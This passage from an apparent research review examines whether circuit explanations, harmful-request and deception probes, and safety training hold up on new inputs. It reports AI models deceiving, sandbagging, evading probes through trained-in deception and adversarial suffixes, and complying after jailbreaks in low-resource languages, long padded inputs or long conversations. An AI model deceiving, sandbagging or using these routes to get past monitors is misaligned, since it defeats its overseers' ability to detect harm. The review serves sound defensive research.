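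To test whether edges found in only one condition helped that condition in particular, the researchers added them to the edges shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

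Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using any circuit. They copied the internal state at the last word from a sequence in one band into a sequence from another, and checked whether the model now produced the first sequence's target. In the four larger models this worked at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying within a band. The models did settle on their answers in later layers when the words were rare. They conclude that the model uses one copying mechanism for all the bands, and that ACDC picks different edges because the network has many interchangeable routes.

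#### Would the method detect a real difference?

A method that always reported a single mechanism would have given the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads harmed only copying, and disabling the MLPs, the other main components, harmed only the memorised answers.

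The method found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help on the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect two separate mechanisms, but it may still miss the subtler competition between mechanisms that can arise in a model trained on ordinary text.

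The method can also miss small effects. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The method would probably have missed a mechanism that mattered for one rare word in 200. The researchers detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for the band-specific edges, but it disappeared when they replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt. That change also reduced accuracy to near zero in the three largest models, so any advantage in those models would have been hard to detect.

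Circuits found on common words also transferred less well to rare words than rare-word circuits did to common words. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92% of the time on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were right only 72% of the time on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Band-specific edges again helped other bands almost as much as their own.

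#### Whole components and single edges

How researchers evaluate a circuit can change the result more than the choice of inputs does. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. If an attention head has 100 outgoing connections and the search selected five, these studies keep the other 95 too.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions, first alone and then with all the connections of the same components kept. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% with the edges alone and about 97% with all the connections. Across the five models, the increase ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points. Much of a published circuit's high accuracy may therefore come from connections that the published explanation leaves out. These connections can also hide the circuit's failure to transfer,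 since they may be what makes it work on new inputs.

### How both findings can be right

The studies varied different aspects of the input. A model can copy rare and common words by the same steps, but it may need different steps to find the eighth item on a list instead of the first, or to deal with three people instead of two. Rai and colleagues also cite work that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier research had identified a single circuit, so a real switch of mechanism is plausible for that task.

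The results agree where the tasks are most similar. Rai and colleagues studied repeated-sequence completion, which is close to the copying task, and found that all nine pairs of circuits transferred both ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results weaken one kind of evidence for separate mechanisms. If repeated searches on similar inputs give different edges, then different edges on different inputs don't show that the algorithm has changed. Retraining can also change which attention heads a model uses for the same task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model six times with different random seeds. All six copies learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads. This criticism doesn't overturn Rai and colleagues' main result, which relies mainly on faithfulness rather than shared edges. In their study, the typical overlap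 was almost the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) as for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54).

Even when a model uses the same components on two inputs, it may not be running the same algorithm. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task. They split each important attention head's attention score into signals, which are the contributions that earlier components make along particular directions. They then removed the largest signals until the head no longer attended to the same word. Each signal they had to remove became an edge in the circuit, and they repeated the process for the components that sent those signals.

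The resulting circuits fell into clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The same head could receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they gave the task in four languages, the models reused many components but often used signals specific to one language. The circuits for related languages were more alike.

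This comparison is finer than a list of heads or edges allows, but Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues did not test whether one cluster's circuit would work on another cluster's prompts. The clusters could differ in how the model encodes the names, with the same algorithm operating on both encodings. The verbal descriptions are also incomplete. In an automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

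### Certified circuits

If the search for a circuit is unstable, one remedy is to keep only the parts that it finds every time. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapted randomised smoothing, the method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, to do this with a guarantee. They take the images or prompts that define a concept, delete each one with probability p, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if they can be confident that the search selects it with a probability above τ. The decision to keep it then stays the same for any change of up to

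r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ)/log p⌋

examples, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, their usual settings for images, log(0.55)/log(0.6) is about 1.17, so the certificate covers a change of one image. Larger datasets allowed certificates for up to 59 changes.

The certificate guarantees that the search would return the same components from a slightly different dataset, but not that those components explain what the model does with a new input. Anani and colleagues mention concurrent work that uses formal verification to certify a fixed circuit against small changes to the input itself. So far, this has been done only on small models and simple images.

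The researchers also tested their certified circuits on shifted images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%. This comparison overstates how good the circuits are, because the researchers built a separate circuit for each class and tested it only on images of that class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A faithful explanation of the network would also have to reproduce its mistakes on the 93% of these photographs it gets wrong.

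Repeating the search on shifted images gave better evidence for a stable core. The certified circuits found on these images generally resembled the ones from ordinary ImageNet photographs more closely than uncertified circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where both kinds of circuit varied greatly from class to class. The comparison used the circuit sizes that gave certification its largest advantage in accuracy, so the typical improvement may be smaller. Still, the results suggest that a network uses some of the same neurons for a class under several kinds of shift.

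### Would better units help?

Heads and neurons may be poor units for an explanation, because superposition lets a single one serve several features. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They can then build circuits from these features.

The autoencoder learns its list of features from activations on some collection of texts, so we might expect the list to depend on that collection. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately with few features. If the collection contains no requests for dangerous chemicals, a feature for such requests would not help it do this. When such a request arrives, the autoencoder has to describe its activations with features learned for other purposes or leave part of them out. The size of this effect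 in practice matters a great deal for any safety claim based on the features. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that features might remove some of the ambiguity they found in ordinary circuits, but they leave open whether circuits built from features are any closer to unique.

### Are explanations tied to their context?

Some alignment researchers doubt that explanations of this kind can support safety claims at all. They argue that a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal processes, so an explanation based on particular components holds only in the context where researchers found it. Their evidence includes self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is removed, and attacks that preserve a model's harmful output while making its activations look harmless.

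The circuit studies support this argument when an explanation is a list of components, because such a list can change when researchers merely repeat the search on similar inputs. A description of what the components do can be much more stable. In the copying task, heads that attend to the previous word pass information to heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. This description fitted both rare and common words, although the lists of edges differed. The claim that every mechanistic explanation is tied to its context is therefore too strong. The entity binding results show that some are, and a developer can't tell which ones from their faithfulness on the original inputs.

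Researchers can check whether the explanation still applies by testing it on new inputs. Unlike ordinary testing, this doesn't require knowing the right answers, because they only compare the circuit's outputs with the full model's. The hospital in the scanner example could do this with unlabelled scans. If the circuit stopped matching the model on scans from the new machine, the developer would know that the explanation no longer applied before a doctor had checked any diagnoses. But this requires having scans from the new machine, and the circuit could match the model well on average while still failing on a few of them.

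The evidence also comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from short, artificial tasks. Rai and colleagues studied each model only on tasks it already did reasonably well, which is standard practice because a circuit is supposed to explain a behaviour the model has. Their results therefore describe how models reach right answers on different inputs, but a safety guarantee depends at least as much on the inputs where the model goes wrong.

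## Do detectors that read a model's activations survive a change of inputs?

Finding a circuit takes many runs of a model on one narrow task, so circuits are impractical for monitoring live traffic. A probe needs far less compute, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe only combines them into a score. OpenAI's monitoring uses probes as the first filter for most activity, and Google has put them into Gemini. If a probe misses a harmful request because the input is unfamiliar, the request may never reach the stronger, more compute-intensive checks that follow.

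### Training a probe and setting its threshold

To train a probe for harmful requests, a developer collects prompts labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), runs the model on each and stores the activations x from one layer. A linear probe computes a score

s(x) = w · x + b

and turns it into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, to minimise the average of

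−y ln σ(s) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(s)).

Suppose a layer has two activations and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −3. A prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 2, which gives it a 0.88 probability of being harmful. A prompt with activations (1, 2) scores −3, which gives it a probability of 0.05.

The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A score of 0, or a probability of one half, is the natural default, but many developers choose the threshold based on the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. If they can accept false alarms on 1 in 100 harmless prompts, they set the threshold just above the scores of 99% of a sample of such prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that the threshold then depends on the sample, and that real users' prompts can differ greatly from a curated collection.

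A change of inputs can harm a probe in two ways. It can spoil the ranking, so that harmful prompts no longer score above harmless ones, or it can shift all the scores, so that the old threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC measures only the ranking, while accuracy also depends on where the threshold sits relative to the scores.

### Near-zero accuracy on new harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the best-known negative result in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. They then tested the probes on three new collections: Dolly, which is all harmless, and HarmBench and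 AdvBench, which are all harmful. The table gives the accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
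| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The last row has the highest accuracy on both harmful collections among all the models tested. A monitor that misses every prompt in HarmBench is useless as it stands, but the result doesn't show that the probe can no longer tell harmful from harmless. Each new collection contains only one class, so a misplaced threshold is enough to produce an accuracy of zero. Suppose a probe has a threshold of 0 and gives these scores:

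| Prompts | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| New | −7, −6, −5 | −3, −2, −1 |

The probe's accuracy on the new harmful prompts is 0%, but every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. With a threshold of −4, the probe would classify all the new prompts correctly.

Superposition can cause this. In the earlier three-feature example, feature 2 pushed dangerous requests below the detector's threshold of 0.75, but they still scored above harmless ones, so a threshold of 0.25 would have caught all the dangerous requests.

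Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, but their figures still put an upper limit on the AUROC. With Gemma 3 27B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. The flagged prompts all scored above every harmful prompt, so the AUROC between the two collections cannot exceed 0.898. It could also be close to 0, if the other harmless prompts scored above the harmful ones too. The published figures therefore don't show whether the probe ranks the prompts fairly well or almost entirely backwards.

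#### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cues the probes had learned. They trained new probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy on the AdvBench and HarmBench versions rose to between 83% and 100%, so the form of the requests had caused most of the false positives.

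Alarming words had a similar effect. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar prompts, so a probe's high accuracy on those prompts is not good evidence that it detects harm.

The rewording test is stronger evidence than the collapse on HarmBench that the detector relies on a shallow cue, because rewording changed the prompts' form but kept their meaning. But the altered prompts are again all of one class, so the test doesn't rule out that the detector still scores the bomb question well above the bread question, with both above the threshold.

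### Rankings and thresholds after a shift

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) measured rankings and thresholds separately. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which are language models before any training as assistants. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, whose harmful and harmless questions share alarming words.

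The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes worked about as well on both. Their AUROC on XSTest was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, and it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

A short calculation shows why the rotation did so little damage. If the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the class averages are d spreads apart, then

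AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

In the simplest case, rotating the direction by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models did better, keeping 88% to 98% of the available separation, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to w, where movement doesn't affect a probe's score.

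Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance much more. Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests as well as harmless ones that sound dangerous. The AUROC on the base models fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic requests. At the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless requests. So a developer who reuses a probe on a successor model should at least check the threshold again, even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

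*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) also found that thresholds failed before rankings did under shifts that preserved the meaning of the prompts. This order does not always hold. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on matched harmful and harmless prompts. Their original thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful prompts, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Probes can also fail when moved between related models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) moved them in the opposite direction, from chat models to their base models, and found AUROCs of only about 0.7.

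Moving the threshold is easy once the developer has suitable data. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the developer can restore the intended false alarm rate using an unlabeled sample of that traffic. But to measure how many harmful requests the new threshold catches, the developer needs harmful requests of the new kind, which may be too rare to collect.

### Long inputs and the probes for Gemini

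Google DeepMind met a different shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, describes probes that learned mostly from short prompts and then had to find an attack request inside as much as a million tokens of computer code. The standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b,

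where n is the number of tokens. It missed 99% of the long attacks.

The detector fails because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 50 tokens of an attack request score +5 each and all others score −1, the average is +4 in a prompt of 60 tokens. In a prompt of a million tokens it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, with weights set by a softmax, as in an attention head. This helps, but the softmax still divides the weight among all the tokens. If each attack token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, 50 attack tokens have about 95% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 2% in a prompt of a million. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

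The solution was to change the pooling rule, which combines the token scores into one. MultiMax keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of weights and adds up these maxima, so harmless text can no longer dilute the signal. The drawback is that any one of a million harmless tokens could score high by accident. A compromise is to slide a ten-token window over the text, take a weighted average within each window, and use the highest average. A single stray token then has less influence, but a run of suspicious tokens still produces a high score.

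The table gives error rates in percent, with false alarms in the first column and missed attacks in the other three. The last row gives results for a language model instructed to judge each prompt.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
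| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Sliding-window probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but made training 22 times as expensive. Both remedies show that the activations already contained the signal. The developers concluded that a detector needs both a suitable design and varied training data to be broadly reliable.

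They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy that did best on separate validation data. Another copy often did much better on the test inputs than the one they kept. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem, which they call underspecification, in whole networks, which have far more weights than these detectors.

#### Referring uncertain cases to a language model

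A cascade uses the probe, which takes little compute, for easy cases and a language model for the rest. It needs two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the higher one, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between.

A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. One version had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

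A cascade helps only when the probe's scores are uncertain on the prompts it would misclassify. A plain linear probe would give a long attack almost the same score as harmless code, so the cascade would seldom pass the attack on for further checking. Checking a random sample of low-scoring prompts, as OpenAI's monitoring does, might expose this fault.

The sliding-window probe still missed 42% of the disguised attacks, and Flash missed 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had created these attacks by rewriting each request as part of a story, and the researchers checked that each rewritten prompt still produced a harmful answer. Attacks that unfold over several turns also remained hard to detect, although the training data included some. The developers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

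### Probes for deception

Detecting deception is harder, because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another. Most researchers create examples by using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to tell the model to be honest or to deceive. They then train a probe to distinguish the two conditions.

Probes trained in this way can depend heavily on the format of the examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using identical answers under honest and deceptive system prompts. The best AUROC was 0.99 on a new set built in the same way, but only 0.71 on role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differed. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, AUROC also fell by 0.20 to 0.28 when testing moved from synthetic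 prompts to longer conversations with real people.

#### Changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked whether more varied training could prevent such failures. He trained probes on factual questions that Gemma 3 models answered truthfully or falsely, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998. He then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child. In the 27B model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

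Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Every AUROC in the table is an average over those four test styles.

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no added styles | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no added styles | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four added styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the collapse was an artifact of narrow training data. Varied training helped, but most of the recovery in the 27B model came before he added any styles. Kumar attributes this difference to the second experiment's use of layer 34 instead of layer 27. The training data therefore accounts for a gain of about 0.06, and the choice of layer may matter far more.

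It is also unclear what these probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the right answer despite instructions to deceive. The probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as real lies. They seem to detect that the model has been told to deceive rather than that its statement is false, though this could still be useful for a monitor.

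#### Different kinds of deception

Changing the kind of deception caused worse failures than changing the style. In the 27B model, Kumar's probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples where the model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the score would give 0.853, but a developer would need labelled examples to know to reverse it.

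Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked for a probe that detects many kinds of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, some of which described a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Across ten test datasets, the probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

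That last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the probe for each dataset after seeing its results on that dataset. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that a developer who knows the kind of deception beforehand can often choose a better probe too. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds they fear most and train a probe for each, though this gives little protection against a kind that nobody expected.

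#### Which directions carry over

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined what a failing probe had learned. They trained the probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. It performed poorly on two of them, one with reports that conceal insider trading and one with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

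They broke the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. They then searched for the components on which a probe trained only on role-playing did best on each new dataset.

| Components available to the probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
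| About 15 chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Most of the ordinary probe's weight was on components that did not carry over to other inputs. Using only the role-playing examples, the language model described what each component seemed to represent and chose 19 that it judged would apply elsewhere. This worked well for insider trading but recovered only a quarter of the possible gain for sandbagging.

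The search used labels from each new dataset to choose the components, so a developer facing an unknown shift could not repeat it. It also chose a different set for each dataset, and only five components appeared in more than one set. The experiment shows that role-playing data can teach a probe to detect other kinds of deception, but it doesn't show that a single set of directions works for all of them.

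### A missing representation or a narrow probe?

One explanation for all these failures is that the model has no stable internal representation of harm or deception for a probe to find. Another is that it has one, but the probe instead learned an easier pattern that happened to fit the training examples.

Several results favour the second explanation. When Wang and colleagues asked their models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, including on the collections where the probes had failed. The models could therefore make this judgement, but asking the question changes the input, and a model may not make the same judgement when it is only reading a request. This objection does not apply to the Gemini results, because there a different way of combining the same token activations detected most of the long attacks.

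Probes trained directly on a new dataset also tend to do well. Natarajan and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain something that separates the classes in each dataset. That could be a different accidental cue each time, which makes this result weaker evidence for a shared representation of deception.

Narrow training alone is less likely to explain why probes fail across kinds of deception. Kumar retrained his probes at the layer that worked best for each new dataset, and on average they did slightly worse. A model may represent several kinds of deception separately. People also use the word for things that have little in common, such as bluffing at cards, hiding a crime and failing a test on purpose.

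Whether a probe survives a change of inputs therefore seems to depend on what changes. When length or style changes, better-designed probes and more varied training recover much of the lost performance, so the loss is better explained by the probe being too narrow. When the inputs include a new kind of deception, or harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, no one has yet shown that a probe can find a stable signal without examples of those inputs.

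Larger models might have more stable representations. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on a 70B Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the role-playing scenarios where theirs reached 0.71. Yet in Kumar's first experiment, the largest Gemma model had the least reliable probe.

An attacker can also exploit what a probe has learned. Kumar cites experiments in which adding specially chosen text to the end of a prompt cut the share of cases a probe caught to almost zero. Kumar also cites experiments in which a model was trained to keep deceiving while its probe score fell to chance. Varied training examples do not cover such attacks, because the attacker searches for inputs that the examples leave out.

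Instructed deception may differ from the kind that most worries safety researchers, in which a model deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind and tested them on the other. It also found that a direction in a model's activations can reveal deception without causing it. Kumar also tried to build a dataset of sandbagging, but left it out because the models rarely complied when told to fail.

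## Does safety training carry over to inputs it did not cover?

Safety training changes a model's weights, unlike a probe, which only reads its activations. Developers can train on only some kinds of request, and they often test on a narrow selection too. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage rules, but this figure came from single questions in English. It applies to requests in Swahili, conversations of fifty messages or tasks where the model has access to a bank account only if safety training carries over to them.

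### Mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation for why safety training might not carry over. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a huge and varied collection of text. Safety training comes later and uses a smaller, less varied set of examples. The model may therefore understand some kinds of input that safety training never covered, and it may answer harmful requests of those kinds as it would any other request. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

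An input that safety training did not cover is a risk only if the model understands it well enough to act on it. A model that cannot read Zulu will not give useful instructions when asked in Zulu how to commit a crime, even if its safety training contained little or no Zulu.

Wei and colleagues distinguish this from competing objectives, where a model's training to be safe conflicts with its training to follow instructions. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two causes apart because developers seldom publish their safety training data. Wei and colleagues inferred from failures they observed in GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 that this data had probably left out certain unusual formats, but this remains a hypothesis.

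They also argue that larger models could make the mismatch worse. Suppose a model understands 80 out of 100 kinds of input and safety training covers 70 of those 80, which leaves 10 that the model understands but safety training doesn't cover. If its successor understands 95 and the developer extends safety training to 80 of them, the gap grows to 15, even though safety training covers more kinds of input than before.

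Inputs can differ from those in safety training in task as well as wording. *SG-Bench* (2024) points out that developers design safety training for tasks where the model writes text, not for tasks where it judges whether a text is safe.

### Languages with little training data

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from two studies of languages with little training data. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe English requests into these languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely as prompts in well-covered ones to produce harmful content, even when the user meant no harm.

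Current models do much better. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested several recent models on translated harmful requests in four of these languages. Only a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

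*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 translations into five other languages, or 9.3%. By the rule of three, the true English rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, which is still well below 9.3%, so the gap is probably real. Some of it may come from poor machine translation or mistakes by the small classifier that labelled the answers. The paper attributes the improvement since 2023 to two more years of multilingual safety training. The older and newer studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting failures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

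Requests translated from English may also be the easiest foreign-language inputs for a model to handle safely. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts grounded in South Asian culture, in 12 Indic languages. Overall, 18.7% of the answers were unsafe. The rate was 20.7% for GPT-4o and almost 50% for a Qwen model. These rates don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar language from the effect of unfamiliar subject matter.

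*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the activation pattern that accompanies refusal in English. For most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced this pattern less than 10% as strongly as harmful prompts in English did. The models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the prompts very similarly, which suggests that they recognised the content but did not connect it to refusal. If so, this is a clear case of mismatched generalisation. But a model could refuse in Hausa through a different activation pattern, so a weak signal does not show that its answers are unsafe.

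Developers can close some of the gap directly. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes a method called Soteria that lowered Llama 3.1's rate of unsafe responses in Bengali from 13% to 8%, and Mistral's in English from 11% to 2%. Some separate models that screen conversations for harm now cover up to 119 languages, though much of their training data is machine-translated from English.

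### Long inputs

*LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on open-ended tasks with long inputs, and most gave safe answers less than 55% of the time. A model's safety on short inputs poorly predicted its safety on long ones.

A longer input can make a model more cautious or less cautious. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

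Safety accounts for only part of these changes. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero and GPT-4.1-nano's had halved. Grok also refused less often, so its ability and its safety both declined. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in other models also had causes unrelated to safety training. A developer who measured only refusals could mistake a model that had lost general ability for a safe or an unsafe one.

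### Conversations of many turns

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot first directs a suicidal user to a hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

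Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three open models became less safe as conversations went on. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim, and a separate classifier labelled every reply. The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time. By the sixth reply this had fallen to between 38% and 61%, and by the fifty-first to between 15% and 44%.

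Later in the conversations, the classifier judged more of the simulated user's messages safe while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. But a message that looks harmless by itself can still continue a harmful request. The study also used only two starting prompts and one classifier, so the percentages may not apply to other subjects.

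A model that is equally safe at every turn is still more likely to give an unsafe reply in a longer conversation, because it gives more replies. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 51 replies has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

Safety also declines in shorter conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine fell below 4.0, which suggests that the extra medical training had weakened their safety training. In *SafeMT* (2025), models that work with images also gave more harmful responses in longer dialogues, but reminders of the safety rules helped.

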